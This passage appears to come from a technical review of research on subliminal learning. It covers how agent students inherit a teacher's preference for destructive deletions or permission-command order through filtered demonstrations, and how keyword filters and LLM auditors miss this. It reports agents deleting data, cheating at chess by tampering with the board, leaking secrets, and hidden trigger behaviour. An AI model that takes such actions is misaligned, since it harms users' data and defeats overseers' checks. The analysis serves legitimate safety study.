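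The teacher had no deletion tool in the second step, so its demonstrations gave the student no order to copy for deletions. By contrast, the demonstrations GPT-5.4-mini gave its students included edits and tests in a single command in half of its turns. The safe trajectories do show the order in which the teacher lists, searches and reads, and the student may well have copied that, but the test doesn't score those calls.

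Discarding whole trajectories is stricter than cutting out single calls, because it also removes what the teacher did just before and after. The 15% figure doesn't show how often the teacher tried to delete something, since words like "remove" also appear in harmless text. A keyword filter also misses any pattern that uses none of its keywords.

### Deletion propensity

Dang and colleagues call their measure the deletion propensity. It is the probability that an agent picks a destructive action, averaged over the ambiguous tasks:

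P_del(θ) = average over tasks t of Σ π_θ(a | t), summed over all destructive actions a

Here π_θ(a | t) is the probability that an agent with weights θ chooses action a on task t. Suppose an agent chooses `delete_file` 30% of the time and `purge_data` 10% of the time on one task, for a 40% chance of a destructive choice. On a second task, its only destructive choice is `terminate_account`, which it chooses 10% of the time. Its deletion propensity over the two tasks is the average of 40% and 10%, or 25%.

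The researchers estimate the deletion propensity from the agent's first substantive action, skipping preparatory steps such as listing a folder or gathering more information. A destructive action scores one and a neutral action scores zero, so the propensity is a first-action rate, like the chmod-first rate.

The deletion propensity depends on which actions are available. The first version lists four destructive actions and five neutral ones, which include `archive`, `suspend` and `flag_for_review`. An agent that picked from these nine at random would have a deletion propensity of 44%. A student that goes from almost zero to 35% may therefore only have lost the original model's strong tendency to avoid deletion, rather than come to favour it over the alternatives. Either change would be dangerous in a working agent, but losing the tendency could result from many kinds of training, including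 training unrelated to deletion. The experiment therefore needs controls that lose this tendency in the same way.

### Single-turn planning

In the simplest setting, the student reads a task and writes a plan in one reply, without running any tools. There, 35.5% of the student's first choices were destructive, compared with 1.2% of the original model's.

Dang and colleagues trained the student with three random seeds, and the rates behind the average varied widely, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. All three are well above 1.2%, which is good evidence that the training had some effect, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Because the three rates differ so much, a rough t-test that takes the original model's rate as fixed gives a p-value of about 0.15, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Testing the three students on more tasks would measure each one's rate more precisely, but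 it wouldn't reduce the differences between them. Only more training runs would show whether 8.8% or 59.8% is the unusual result.

This matters to anyone who wants to check a single student before using it. Although the data was made the same way in both cases, a developer who got the first seed would see an agent that usually starts with a destructive action, while one who got the second would see a small problem.

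### The first version and the revision

The first version of the paper reported a much larger effect. When teacher and student were both Llama models with eight billion parameters (8B), the student chose a destructive action on all 20 test tasks, while the original model did so on one (5%). Two other students of an 8B teacher, a Llama model with three billion parameters (3B) and Qwen 7B, which is from a different model family, also reached 100%. Students of the 3B teacher reached only 35% and 10%.

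The November 2026 revision lowers the figure from 100% to 35.5% and withdraws two of the original claims, one of them in its section on how many alternatives the agent has. The ICLR 2026 listing of the paper by Dang and colleagues still shows the old abstract, so the 100% figure remains in circulation. Citations should use the later result, which is reported with its variation between seeds.

The old figures also look less reliable than described. The first version reports them as averages over three seeds, but every rate in both of its results tables is a multiple of 5%, as a single run of 20 tasks would produce. Averages over three such runs would often fall between those multiples, at values such as 31.7% or 98.3%.

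### Plans with one action

Single-turn planning rose partly because the safe trajectories used as demonstrations contained short plans with one action. A student trained on such plans learns to commit to an action immediately.

Training on short plans can raise the student's deletion propensity without making it more likely to choose a destructive action when it acts. Suppose the original model takes a substantive action in 20% of its plans and only gathers information in the rest. If one in ten of its substantive actions is destructive, and plans with no substantive action score zero, its deletion propensity is 2%. If training on short plans then makes it take a substantive action every time, its deletion propensity rises to 10%, even if the share of those actions that are destructive stays at one in ten. This increase doesn't depend on whether the teacher tends to delete.

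The first version already contained a hint of this. Its control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, yet the student's deletion rate rose from 5% to 25%. The teacher deleted on only 10% of the tasks. The difference could be chance, since the student deleted on five tasks, the teacher on two and the baseline on one. But if the difference is real, copying the teacher's preference can't explain why the student deleted more often than its teacher, and a habit of committing quickly could. The paper's criterion for subliminal transfer was that a control student should stay close to the baseline, which this one did not clearly do.

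A better comparison uses a control student whose demonstrations have the same format but don't come from a teacher trained to delete. Both students have the same reason to act quickly, so any remaining gap is more likely to come from the teacher's preference. When the agents could inspect as much as they liked before choosing, the student of the deletion-trained teacher was still 20 points above this control.

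That 20-point gap is the most important number in the study. It is smaller than the 34-point difference between the student and the original model in single-turn planning, but the settings differ, so subtracting them doesn't give the exact share that comes from format. The gap does show that format alone doesn't explain the result, though variation between training runs is again the main reason for caution. If the students in this comparison differ from each other as much as the three in single-turn planning did, the gap is smaller than the typical difference between two seeds.

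### When the calls really run

A plan only describes what the agent would do. Dang and colleagues also tested students by executing their tool calls and returning the results to them. In these tests, 33.9% of the students' episodes ended in destruction, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

This is stronger evidence than the planning result in one respect. A model that plans to delete a file might not do so after reading it, but here the student could learn more before acting and still destroyed something in about a third of episodes. The original model's rate was also higher than in planning, perhaps because a longer episode gives an agent more chances to delete.

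The two measures can disagree about the same behaviour. The first version counts `create_backup` as a neutral action, so an agent that backs up a suspicious file and then deletes it scores zero on deletion propensity. Its first substantive choice is neutral, even though the file is gone by the end of the episode. An agent that deletes the file without a backup counts as destructive on both measures. The first choice is arguably the better guide here to whether the data are recoverable, but the end of the episode better shows how often the agent deletes at all.

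### Deleting first is different from deleting before looking

The two deletion measures, like the chmod-first rate, don't show whether an agent inspected anything before it acted. An agent that runs `stat` on the billing service's configuration file and then deletes it scores the same as one that deletes it immediately.

A student with a high deletion propensity could therefore inspect more often than the original model, less often, or equally often. The format effect makes less inspection plausible in single-turn planning, since a student that commits at once skips the preparatory steps. But it would have learned this from the short plans it saw, so it would be copying a visible pattern rather than inheriting an unseen preference.

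Showing that the agent deletes objects before inspecting them would require counting how often, in the same episodes, it inspected an object before deleting it. The executed runs would be suitable because they record every call in order.

### `chmod` first

In the second experiment, agents wrote ordinary shell commands instead of choosing tools from a list. The researchers trained the teacher to use `chmod` first on tasks that involve permissions, then filtered its demonstrations and trained students on them as before. They measured each student's chmod-first rate, which ignores read-only commands.

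The table gives the results from the first version, on 20 tasks.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's rate | Original model | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 100% | 5% | 30% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 80% | 10% | 15% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 95% | 0% | 45% |
| Llama 8B, random tasks (control) | Llama 8B | 0% | 5% | 5% |

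Each task is worth five percentage points, so the 3B pair's rise from 10% to 15% is a single task. The 8B student of the 3B teacher didn't change. For the 8B pair, 30% against 5% is six tasks against one. If each rate comes from one run of 20 separate tasks, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so this result is only suggestive. The other two students' 45-point rises are much too large to be due to chance in the choice of tasks.

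However, the two students with the strongest results in the table, Llama 3B and Qwen 7B, have no controls of their own. The only control student is a Llama 8B model, and its rate stayed at 5%. That supports the result for the 8B pair, but it can't show how ordinary fine-tuning on filtered shell trajectories would affect the other two.

The error bars in the revised paper's `chmod` table match 60 trials, but the paper reports 20 tasks, so each task probably ran three times. Three runs of one task provide less information than runs of three different tasks, because a model that uses `chmod` on a task once will often do so again. For a rate of 30%, the usual margin of error would be about 20 points with 20 independent trials and 12 points with 60. The true uncertainty is probably between the two, not counting differences between training seeds.

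The rate is also hard to interpret because the paper calls `chmod` and its alternatives semantically equivalent, but they do different things, as `chown` and `chmod` do in the billing example. Another alternative, `setfacl`, edits a list of who may access a file, for example to let one more user read it, according to the manual page *setfacl(1)*.

The broken billing file needs both `chown` and `chmod`, so the chmod-first rate on that task reflects the order of the calls. But `setfacl` alone can let one colleague read a private file. An agent that uses `chmod` for this instead has chosen a different method, perhaps one that opens the file to more people than intended, and it counts as chmod-first even if it runs no second command. The rate therefore mixes the order of calls with the choice of method. It is also hard to interpret because an agent that never issues a permission command lowers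 it just as an agent that starts with `chown` does.

### Twenty-six tasks on Terminal-Bench

Dang and colleagues also looked for the preference on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks were not designed to elicit it. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes these tasks as complete workflows, such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Permissions are a minor part of most work of this kind.

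The student changed permissions on only 26 tasks, and the preference appeared on two of them. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 25%. Dang and colleagues rightly don't rely on this result.

The original model changed permissions on 85 tasks and the student on 26, which suggests that training altered how much the student did as well as which commands it chose. The student's 26 cases showed no strong preference, but even if they had, the two models' rates would have been based on different sets of tasks, and the tasks on which the student got as far as changing permissions may not be typical. A fair comparison would use only the tasks on which both models changed permissions, of which there are at most 26.

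### Trigger phrases

An inherited preference would be harder to find if it appeared only under certain conditions. Dang and colleagues tested whether a student could pick up a trigger phrase along with the behaviour from filtered demonstrations, so that it would misbehave only when the phrase was present. They found no such transfer.

Dubiński and colleagues found that students can pick up a conditional behavior they were never shown, in a setting without tools. They trained a teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teacher then wrote sequences of numbers, and students trained on about 90,000 of them. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names that the teacher had trained on (15.0% to 38.8% across three seeds) and on none of the prompts with male names.

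The amount and kind of data probably explain much of the conflict. Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry far more information than the text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on the text, they used 4.5 million sequences, and the student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. The rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training. Dang and colleagues' first version used only a few hundred trajectories. If the trigger experiment was of a similar size, its null result shows that the behaviour doesn't transfer easily, but is weak evidence that the behaviour can't transfer at all.

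### Cheating at chess and leaking secrets

Two other experiments make it more plausible that an agent can learn a tendency to take an action from data that never include that action.

The first is also by Dubiński and colleagues, who used a chess environment in which an agent plays against an engine and can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board state. They made a teacher cheat by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these sequences attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Control students, trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher or from teachers with random vectors added, did so in at most 7.3%.

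The three students' rates were 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%, far more consistent than the deletion results. The controls' training data had the same format, so a habit of committing quickly can't explain the difference. But the students again learned from the teacher's probabilities, which saved trajectories normally lack. The researchers counted attempts to cheat but didn't record whether a student looked at the board or its files before tampering with them.

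In the second experiment, from *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic tool-call trajectories in which an agent sometimes did something harmful, such as lowering the priority of another program's process. Dixit then had a model remove the harmful calls and trained a second student on what was left. A third student learned from trajectories that were harmless from the start.

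The test was unrelated to the training tasks. It ran one scenario in a simulated company 1,000 times and measured how often the student leaked confidential information.

| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Trajectories with harmful calls | 24.9% |
| The same trajectories with harmful calls removed | 24.6% |
| Trajectories harmless from the start | 15.5% |
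| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful calls made almost no difference. The row for harmless trajectories shows that more than half of the rise over the original model appeared without any harmful intent in the data. Only the gap between 24.6% and 15.5%, about nine points, seems specific to the harmful origin.

That gap has more than one possible cause. In Dixit's example, the original trajectory has eight calls and the filtered one has five. Two of the three deleted calls checked how much processing power other programs were using, so the filter removed inspection calls as well as the harmful change that followed. The harmless version of the task had six calls and partly different tools. The two kinds of data therefore differ in length, tools and the order of steps, and Dixit leaves open whether the student picked up the tendency from the tool names or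 from the order of the calls. The results also come from a single prompt, and another wording might give different rates.

Unlike the tendency to delete, leaking was not trained into the teacher. The experiment supports the general idea that removing bad actions doesn't remove everything a student can learn from a trajectory, but it is weaker evidence that a specific preference, such as deleting first, will reappear in the student.

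### Students from another model family

The Qwen result is the hardest to reconcile with other researchers' findings. In the first version, a Qwen 7B student of a Llama 8B teacher went from 20% to 100% on deletion and from 0% to 45% on `chmod`. The 3B Llama pair, whose teacher and student started from the same model, rose by only 35 points on deletion and five on `chmod`.

Subliminal learning usually works better when the teacher and student share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues note that the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not between models with different ones. They saw the same pattern with letter counting. After their Qwen teacher had practised it, another Qwen model improved at it by training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%. Liu, Dong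 and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, also found much weaker transfer between different models than within one.

One possible explanation is that agent trajectories are much easier for another model to interpret than number sequences, because they are readable text about files and accounts. Any student can learn from them to write a short plan and act at once. If so, some of what passed from Llama to Qwen was visible in the demonstrations, and "subliminal" is the wrong word for it. Training a Qwen student on plans in the same format from a Llama teacher with no preference for deletion would help to settle this. If that student also became destructive, the format would be the cause. If it didn't, the preference would have passed between model families in some way that the number experiments did not reveal.

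## How could a preference pass through filtered demonstrations?

Nobody has found what carries the preference. In the deletion experiment, the plans that survived filtering differed from ordinary ones in their style, the prompts they answered and the tools they named, but no experiment shows that any of these differences caused the student's choices. Another explanation, from research on number sequences, is that training on almost anything a teacher writes may move the student's weights towards the teacher's. The preference could then pass to the student without a signal in any particular plan.

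### The filter and the auditor

Dang and colleagues revised their experiment so that the biased teacher had deletion tools in its menu while it did the safe tasks, and it often used them. When asked to record the outcome of an incident review, for example, it planned to delete the review file. The keyword filter now had 25 patterns and also discarded any trajectory that named a destructive tool.

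The researchers then added an auditor, a language model that read one plan at a time and flagged anything that mentioned, implied or prepared for getting rid of something. Its instructions told it to flag a plan if it was unsure. In a small trial, it caught all five destructive plans that contained none of the filter's keywords and passed all three harmless ones. On the experiment's data, it removed one trajectory of 1,200, a call to `purge_records()` that the filter had missed. (The total seems to include plans that the filter had already discarded, since only 436 survived.)

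After this removal, the students' average rate of destructive first choices rose from 35.5% to 41.8%. The whole rise came from the one student whose data had changed, whose rate went from 8.8% to 27.8%. Losing a single destructive example is very unlikely to have taught it to delete, so the jump mostly shows how sensitive these students are to small changes in training. The more useful result is that the auditor found so little. If the surviving plans carry a preference, a language model reading them one by one could not detect it.

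### Short plans and blunt wording

The biased teacher's plans average 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the original model's, and usually contain one tool call instead of three or four. When asked to record the results of a load test, the teacher wrote one sentence telling the agent to use `generate_report()`. The original model wrote a numbered plan to generate a report and archive it, then praised the plan's efficiency.

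Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets of plans using only word counts, and it had an AUC of 1.000 in every run. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random plan from the biased teacher a higher score than a random plan from the other set, so guessing gives 0.5.

Two kinds of control teacher write in the same short style as the biased teacher but did not learn to delete. One kind learned from random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, learned from the same 150 tasks as the biased teacher, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. When students planned in a single reply, those of the random-task controls chose a destructive action first on 16.4% of tasks and those of the format-matched controls on 6.9%, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When students could inspect before acting, these rates were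 5.1% and 4.9%, close to the original model's 3.2%, while the rate for the biased teacher's student was 24.9%.

Dang and colleagues' controls rule out short plans and blunt commands as the main cause of the remaining gap, but not subtler differences in wording. A classifier using only phrasing could still distinguish the biased teacher's plans from the format-matched control's, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. The controls therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that style can't explain how the preference for deletion is passed on.

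### Which prompts survive

The filter removed 39% to 84% of the biased teachers' output, but at most three of the 400 trajectories from either kind of control. Each teacher had answered 60 different prompts, and many of these no longer appeared in the biased teachers' data after filtering.

| Trajectories kept, of 400 | Prompts still represented, of 60 | Student's destructive first choices |
|---|---|---|
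| 64 | 22 | 59.8% |
| 127 | 38 | 37.8% |
| 245 | 52 | 8.8% |

The student with the least data was the most destructive, but chance alone would put three students in this exact order one time in six. Dang and colleagues found the same tendency in eight of ten conditions, which is suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.109). There is also a simple alternative explanation, in which a teacher with a stronger preference for deletion writes more plans that the filter removes, leaving its student with less data. That teacher may also influence its student more by some other route.

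Filtering could affect what a student learns even if the surviving plans contain no trace of the preference. One prompt asked the agent to check old session data and recommend a cleanup, which makes deletion tempting. If a control teacher answers with a mild tool, its student practices choosing mild tools in such cases. If the biased teacher answers with a deletion, the filter removes the plan. Both students learn to act quickly, but the biased teacher's student sees fewer tempting cases handled mildly. Researchers could test this by training a control student only on the prompts that survived in the biased teacher's data.

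Other research shows that the choice of examples can carry a preference. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe logit-linear selection, in which the teacher scores pairs of existing answers rather than writing its own. The student then trains on the pairs that best fit a hidden instruction, such as one to flatter the user. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, yet training on them produces the instructed behaviour even when the student and teacher are different models. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge's traits can pass to a student through the judge's scores alone.

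These methods favour examples that fit the preference, whereas a keyword filter removes the examples that show it most openly. They therefore show that selection is a possible explanation, but not that it is a likely one. Results from larger models make it less likely. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the teachers' data, yet the students chose destructive actions first on 33.1% and 22.8% of tasks, compared with 3.8% and 6.6% for the original models. The preference can therefore pass through without heavy selection, although lighter selection could still contribute.

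Heavy filtering can also prevent transfer. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), one teacher model with a preference for owls mostly wrote text when asked for numbers. A filter that allowed only numbers removed about 98% of its output, leaving too little to pass on the preference.

### Mild tools and their order

If students only copied the tools in the surviving plans, the deletion student should have become more cautious, because the biased teacher's surviving plans used less consequential tools on average than the format-matched control's. Dang and colleagues ranked tools by how consequential they are, with 0 as the most consequential. The average rank was 11.2 to 12.0 for the biased teacher and 9.4 to 10.0 for the control.

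Students in this experiment seem to copy the tools they see. The format-matched teacher preferred reversible actions, which the filter lets through. On tasks that called for deletion, its student took the reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. This makes the deletion result harder to explain, because the student in that case moved in the opposite direction from its examples.

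A classifier that used only the sequence of tools could also distinguish the biased teacher's plans from the format-matched control's, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.78. Given a random plan from each set, it would identify the biased teacher's about three times in four. The comparison used only prompts with plans in both sets, so missing prompts don't explain the score.

This shows that the plans differ, but not that the difference affects the student. The classifier could score just as well if the biased teacher preferred `list_records()` to `search_database()`, a preference with no obvious link to deleting files. To show that the difference does affect the student, researchers would have to change the tool sequences in the training data, keep everything else the same and see whether the student's deletions changed.

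The score is also weak evidence about order. The biased teacher's plans contain 1.0 to 1.2 tool calls on average, so if every plan has at least one call, no more than about a fifth have a second. Most of the difference probably comes from which tool is in the plan. Detecting a hidden preference for a particular order of calls would require longer trajectories.

Dang and colleagues say they cannot identify what in the filtered demonstrations carries the preference. They add that the text may contain no such carrier, because distillation may bring the student's weights closer to the teacher's in general.

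### A pull towards the teacher

The idea comes from Cloud and colleagues' 2025 work on subliminal learning. Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with the same weights. Training the teacher to have a new preference changes its weights, which also slightly alters its output on unrelated tasks. When the student learns to match that output, its weights tend to move in the same direction as the teacher's did, which can give it some of the preference.

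A model with two weights, a and b, shows how a preference can pass through filtered demonstrations. Both weights start at zero. The output on safe tasks is a + b, and the tendency to delete is b. Training the teacher to delete raises b to 1, which also raises its output on safe tasks to 1. The student is trained only on that output. Gradient descent raises a and b equally, because both affect the output equally, and stops when each is 0.5. The student now matches the teacher on safe tasks and has half its tendency to delete. If the tendency to delete were b − a instead, the same training would leave the student's tendency at zero.

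Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the general version. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a matrix that records how strongly each output in the training data responds to each weight. The student's first step is then approximately proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is:

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the first step never leads away from the teacher. It leads towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs in the training data. Zhang and Chen stress that the argument holds only close to the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee the direction of later steps.

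Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the later steps in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match three of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It recognized 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Its updates were barely aligned with learning digits, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. But when the researchers removed the small part of the updates that was aligned, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. An alignment too weak to notice at any one step can therefore have a large effect by the end of training.

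However, shared starting weights don't guarantee transfer. Zhang and Chen trained networks to classify both digits and clothing, then taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Among students that matched the teacher only on digits, small, simple networks acquired about 41% of its confusion rate, and convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, acquired almost none. Transfer depends on how much the two tasks rely on the same weights. An agent's safe and ambiguous tasks involve similar files, accounts and tools, so the overlap could be large, but Dang and colleagues did not measure it.

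Another result fits a general pull less well. In the trigger-phrase test, the teachers' destructive rates were 18%, 35% and 64% when the phrase was present, but the phrase changed their students' rates by at most one point. Dang and colleagues suggest that these teachers had learned the preference too weakly, because only half of their training examples were destructive.

### Teachers and students with different starting weights

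Cloud and colleagues' argument assumes shared starting weights. Later work shows that transfer is possible without them, though usually weaker.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained teachers to prefer certain animals, then trained students on the teachers' number sequences. They used small models whose starting weights and original training data order they could vary separately. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred their teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median gain among these of 35.3 percentage points. When both the weights and the data order differed, 19% of students passed that threshold, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Preferences also transferred between models of different sizes and designs.

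When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers who train on probabilities therefore can't rely on a different model family to block transfer. Those who train on saved trajectories have more reason to expect a weak effect, although tool calls may behave differently from numbers.

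The revised deletion results don't follow the pattern expected if transfer depended on shared weights. Destructive first choices rose by 34.3 points when teacher and student were the same 8B Llama model, but by only 7.1 points when both were the same 3B model. They rose by 13.0 and 14.8 points when one of these models taught the other, and by an average of 9.3 points in Qwen students of the 8B teacher. However, these rates come from single-reply planning, where the short style alone raises them. The Qwen average also combines very different results, since two students rose to more than 35% and the third fell to 3.6%, well below the original model's 16.2%.

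Tang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the numbers mattered. They replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often the teacher used each number first, so that no number depended on the prompt or the numbers before it. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in one model family and 5–36% in another. A preference can thus pass through how often things appear, without any pattern in their order. An agent could similarly influence its student through how often it names each tool, even if a developer shuffled the calls.

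### What the student takes on

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns one direction in its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Adding a fixed vector in that direction makes the model behave as if it had the preference. They found that the activations of students trained on number sequences shifted in nearly the same direction as their teachers' activations. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which may explain why transfer between them is often weak.

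A general preference for deletion seems simple enough for one direction to represent, but nobody has tested this in the deletion students. More complicated traits may need more than one. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, and a single vector fitted directly to the task did about as well. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the student's predictions still explained 29%, but the vector explained only 11%. A habit such as "inspect customer files but delete temporary ones" might also be too complicated for one vector but still pass to a student.

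The student may also pick up a broader preference than the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of the cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. A student of a deletion-trained teacher might therefore develop a broader preference for drastic actions. The deletion measure can't show this, because it counts only four destructive tools and treats everything else as neutral.

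The training method affects how much of a preference passes to the student. Feng and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small, restricted adjustment. They trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the most restricted adjustment. Dang and colleagues used LoRA for all their models, so full fine-tuning on the same plans might produce a smaller effect.

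Feng and colleagues also found that more distinct examples strengthened transfer. The deletion students show the opposite pattern, since the most destructive one learned from only 64 plans, which total fewer than 900 words. This is a reason to doubt that the deletion result works the same way as the number experiments. The strength of each teacher's preference, or the choice of surviving prompts, may matter more than the number of distinct examples.

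### After the teacher's data are gone

A preference can also develop after the student has stopped training on the teacher's output. Most training software uses an optimizer that keeps a running average of recent updates, which influences the next ones. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) trained one copy of a small model on numbers from an owl-biased teacher and another on numbers from a neutral one, then copied only the running average from the first into the second. The transfer itself did not change the second copy's output, but that copy's weights and internal activations drifted as it trained on data from neither teacher.

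The later training also determined which way the preference went. Xu continued training from the same points on 42 sequences of ordinary data. Earlier training from the owl-biased teacher raised the preference for owls in 29 of them and lowered it in 13. Each continuation lasted eight updates, and Xu measured small changes in the probability of an answer, so the results don't show that an agent would start or stop deleting files. But developers often train an agent in several stages. If a preference for deleting files behaves like the one for owls, a test right after training on the filtered demonstrations could miss a tendency that later training brings out.

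## How can an ordering bias be found in training data?

A developer can look for an ordering bias by counting how often each order of calls occurs and comparing the counts with a suitable reference. This takes five steps:

1. Convert the trajectories to a common format.
2. Label each call as inspection or state-changing, and record its target.
3. Mark the pairs of calls that the teacher could have made in either order.
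4. Compute order statistics for those pairs.
5. Compare the results with random valid orders or with another teacher's runs.

Counting the orderings is easier than getting the labels and the reference right. A mistake in either can make a bias appear where there is none, or hide a real one.

### Turning logs into lists of calls

Harnesses keep their logs in different formats. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, needed 45 parsers to read 64,380 bug-fixing runs from 43 harnesses. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) starts from 345,667 public trajectories and converts them to one format, in which each step contains one model response, its tool calls and their results.

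Keeping the calls in a response together helps because the model writes them all before it sees any results. If it requests `stat` and `chown` in one response, `stat` can't inform `chown`, even if `stat` comes first in the log, so an auditor should count this as a tie. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a test of tool-using agents, also ignores the order of calls within a step. However, logs don't always show which calls belong together. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Resolve Rate Hides* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may split one response across several log entries, so calls made together can look sequential.

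The next step is to label the calls. Ma and colleagues match each action against 184 known patterns and sort it into one of six categories, such as exploration, modification or test. They checked 500 turns by hand and found close agreement, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). However, those turns came from only five of the 43 harnesses. They also list `sed` as a modification, but `sed -n '1,40p'` only prints 40 lines of a file. A parser that uses only the command's name will record an edit when a teacher reads a file this way.

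The auditor also needs to know each call's target, because an agent can inspect one thing and then change another. For example, it might list `/tmp` and then edit the billing service's configuration.

### Finding the interchangeable pairs

*AgentTrails* (2026) notes that logs rarely record which calls depend on which, and that neighbouring calls may be unrelated. The auditor has to work out the dependencies from other evidence, which varies in quality. *TraceCompiler* (2026) describes an earlier system that grades each dependency as observed, declared or inferred. In the billing example, an auditor can observe that `chown` depends on the lookup if the account name in the lookup's output reappears in the `chown` command.

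For a large collection of tools, inferring the dependencies may be the only practical option. Yue and colleagues had three language models vote on each pair of tools, in each direction, and used a fourth to break ties. This is a reasonable first pass, but it judges each pair in general, and whether order matters can depend on the file. On Linux, for example, `chown` can clear a set-user-ID bit that `chmod` has set, so their order matters for some files but not others. The most reliable check is to run both orders in fresh containers and compare the final states.

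The auditor should not treat an order as required just because it is common. Liu and Li (2026), in *SkillGraph*, built a graph of tool orders from 49,831 successful runs. In those runs, a tool that lists supported currencies was followed directly by a currency converter 78% of the time, and the converter was never followed directly by the listing tool. Liu and Li treat this as a dependency because the list supplies the currencies the converter accepts, though they acknowledge that one call following another doesn't prove that data passed between them. An agent could probably guess the codes for dollars and euros without the list, just as it could guess the account name `billing`. If an auditor takes the dependencies from the same trajectories being audited, the auditor will mistake the teacher's strongest habits for requirements.

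Rare counterexamples are valuable in training data, and they are also useful in tests. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) includes valid but unusual orders in about 20% of its tool-ordering questions, so that a model can't do well just by memorizing the common ones.

### The precedence rate and its margin of error

Suppose a dataset contains ten successful runs of each of 20 file-repair tasks, all with the same dependencies as the billing repair. All 200 runs include both `chmod` and `chown`, and `chmod` comes first in 164 of them, a precedence rate of 82%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 76% to 87%.

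But runs of the same task tend to be alike, so 200 runs contain less information than 200 separate tasks would. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. With n runs in total and m runs per task, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the effective sample size is 200/3.7, or about 54, and the interval widens to about 70% to 90%. Collecting ten more runs of each task would raise the effective sample size only to about 60, while doubling the number of tasks would raise it to 108. An auditor who wants a more precise rate should therefore look for more tasks before more runs.

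The precedence rate ignores what happens between the two calls and how far apart they are. It also needs a rule for repeated calls. If the auditor counts only the first use of each, `stat`, `chown`, `stat` looks the same as `stat`, `chown`, and the rate misses the check after the change. The rate also excludes runs with only one of the two calls, which can distort it if the teacher uses a different order on the tasks that need both.

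Searching through many pairs can also turn up apparent biases by chance. Thirty kinds of call form 435 pairs, so even if the teacher had no preferences, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 22 of them as biased. A simple precaution is to look for candidate pairs in half of the tasks and test them in the other half.

### Choosing a reference

A random choice among the 15 valid orders of the billing repair would give `chmod` a precedence rate of 67%. The teacher's rate of 82% is only about 15 points higher, so its preference for `chmod` is weaker than the 82% alone suggests.

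The random agent used as a reference could pick one of the 15 complete orders at random, or it could pick at random among the calls possible at each step. The first agent runs `chmod` before `chown` in 67% of runs. The second runs `chmod` before the lookup half the time. Otherwise it does the lookup first, and `chmod` and `chown` are then equally likely to come next, so `chmod` comes before `chown` in 75% of runs overall. The 70–90% interval excludes 67% but includes 75%, so the data are evidence of a habit only if the auditor compares them with the first agent. The second is arguably closer to how a real agent works, since it chooses one call at a time.

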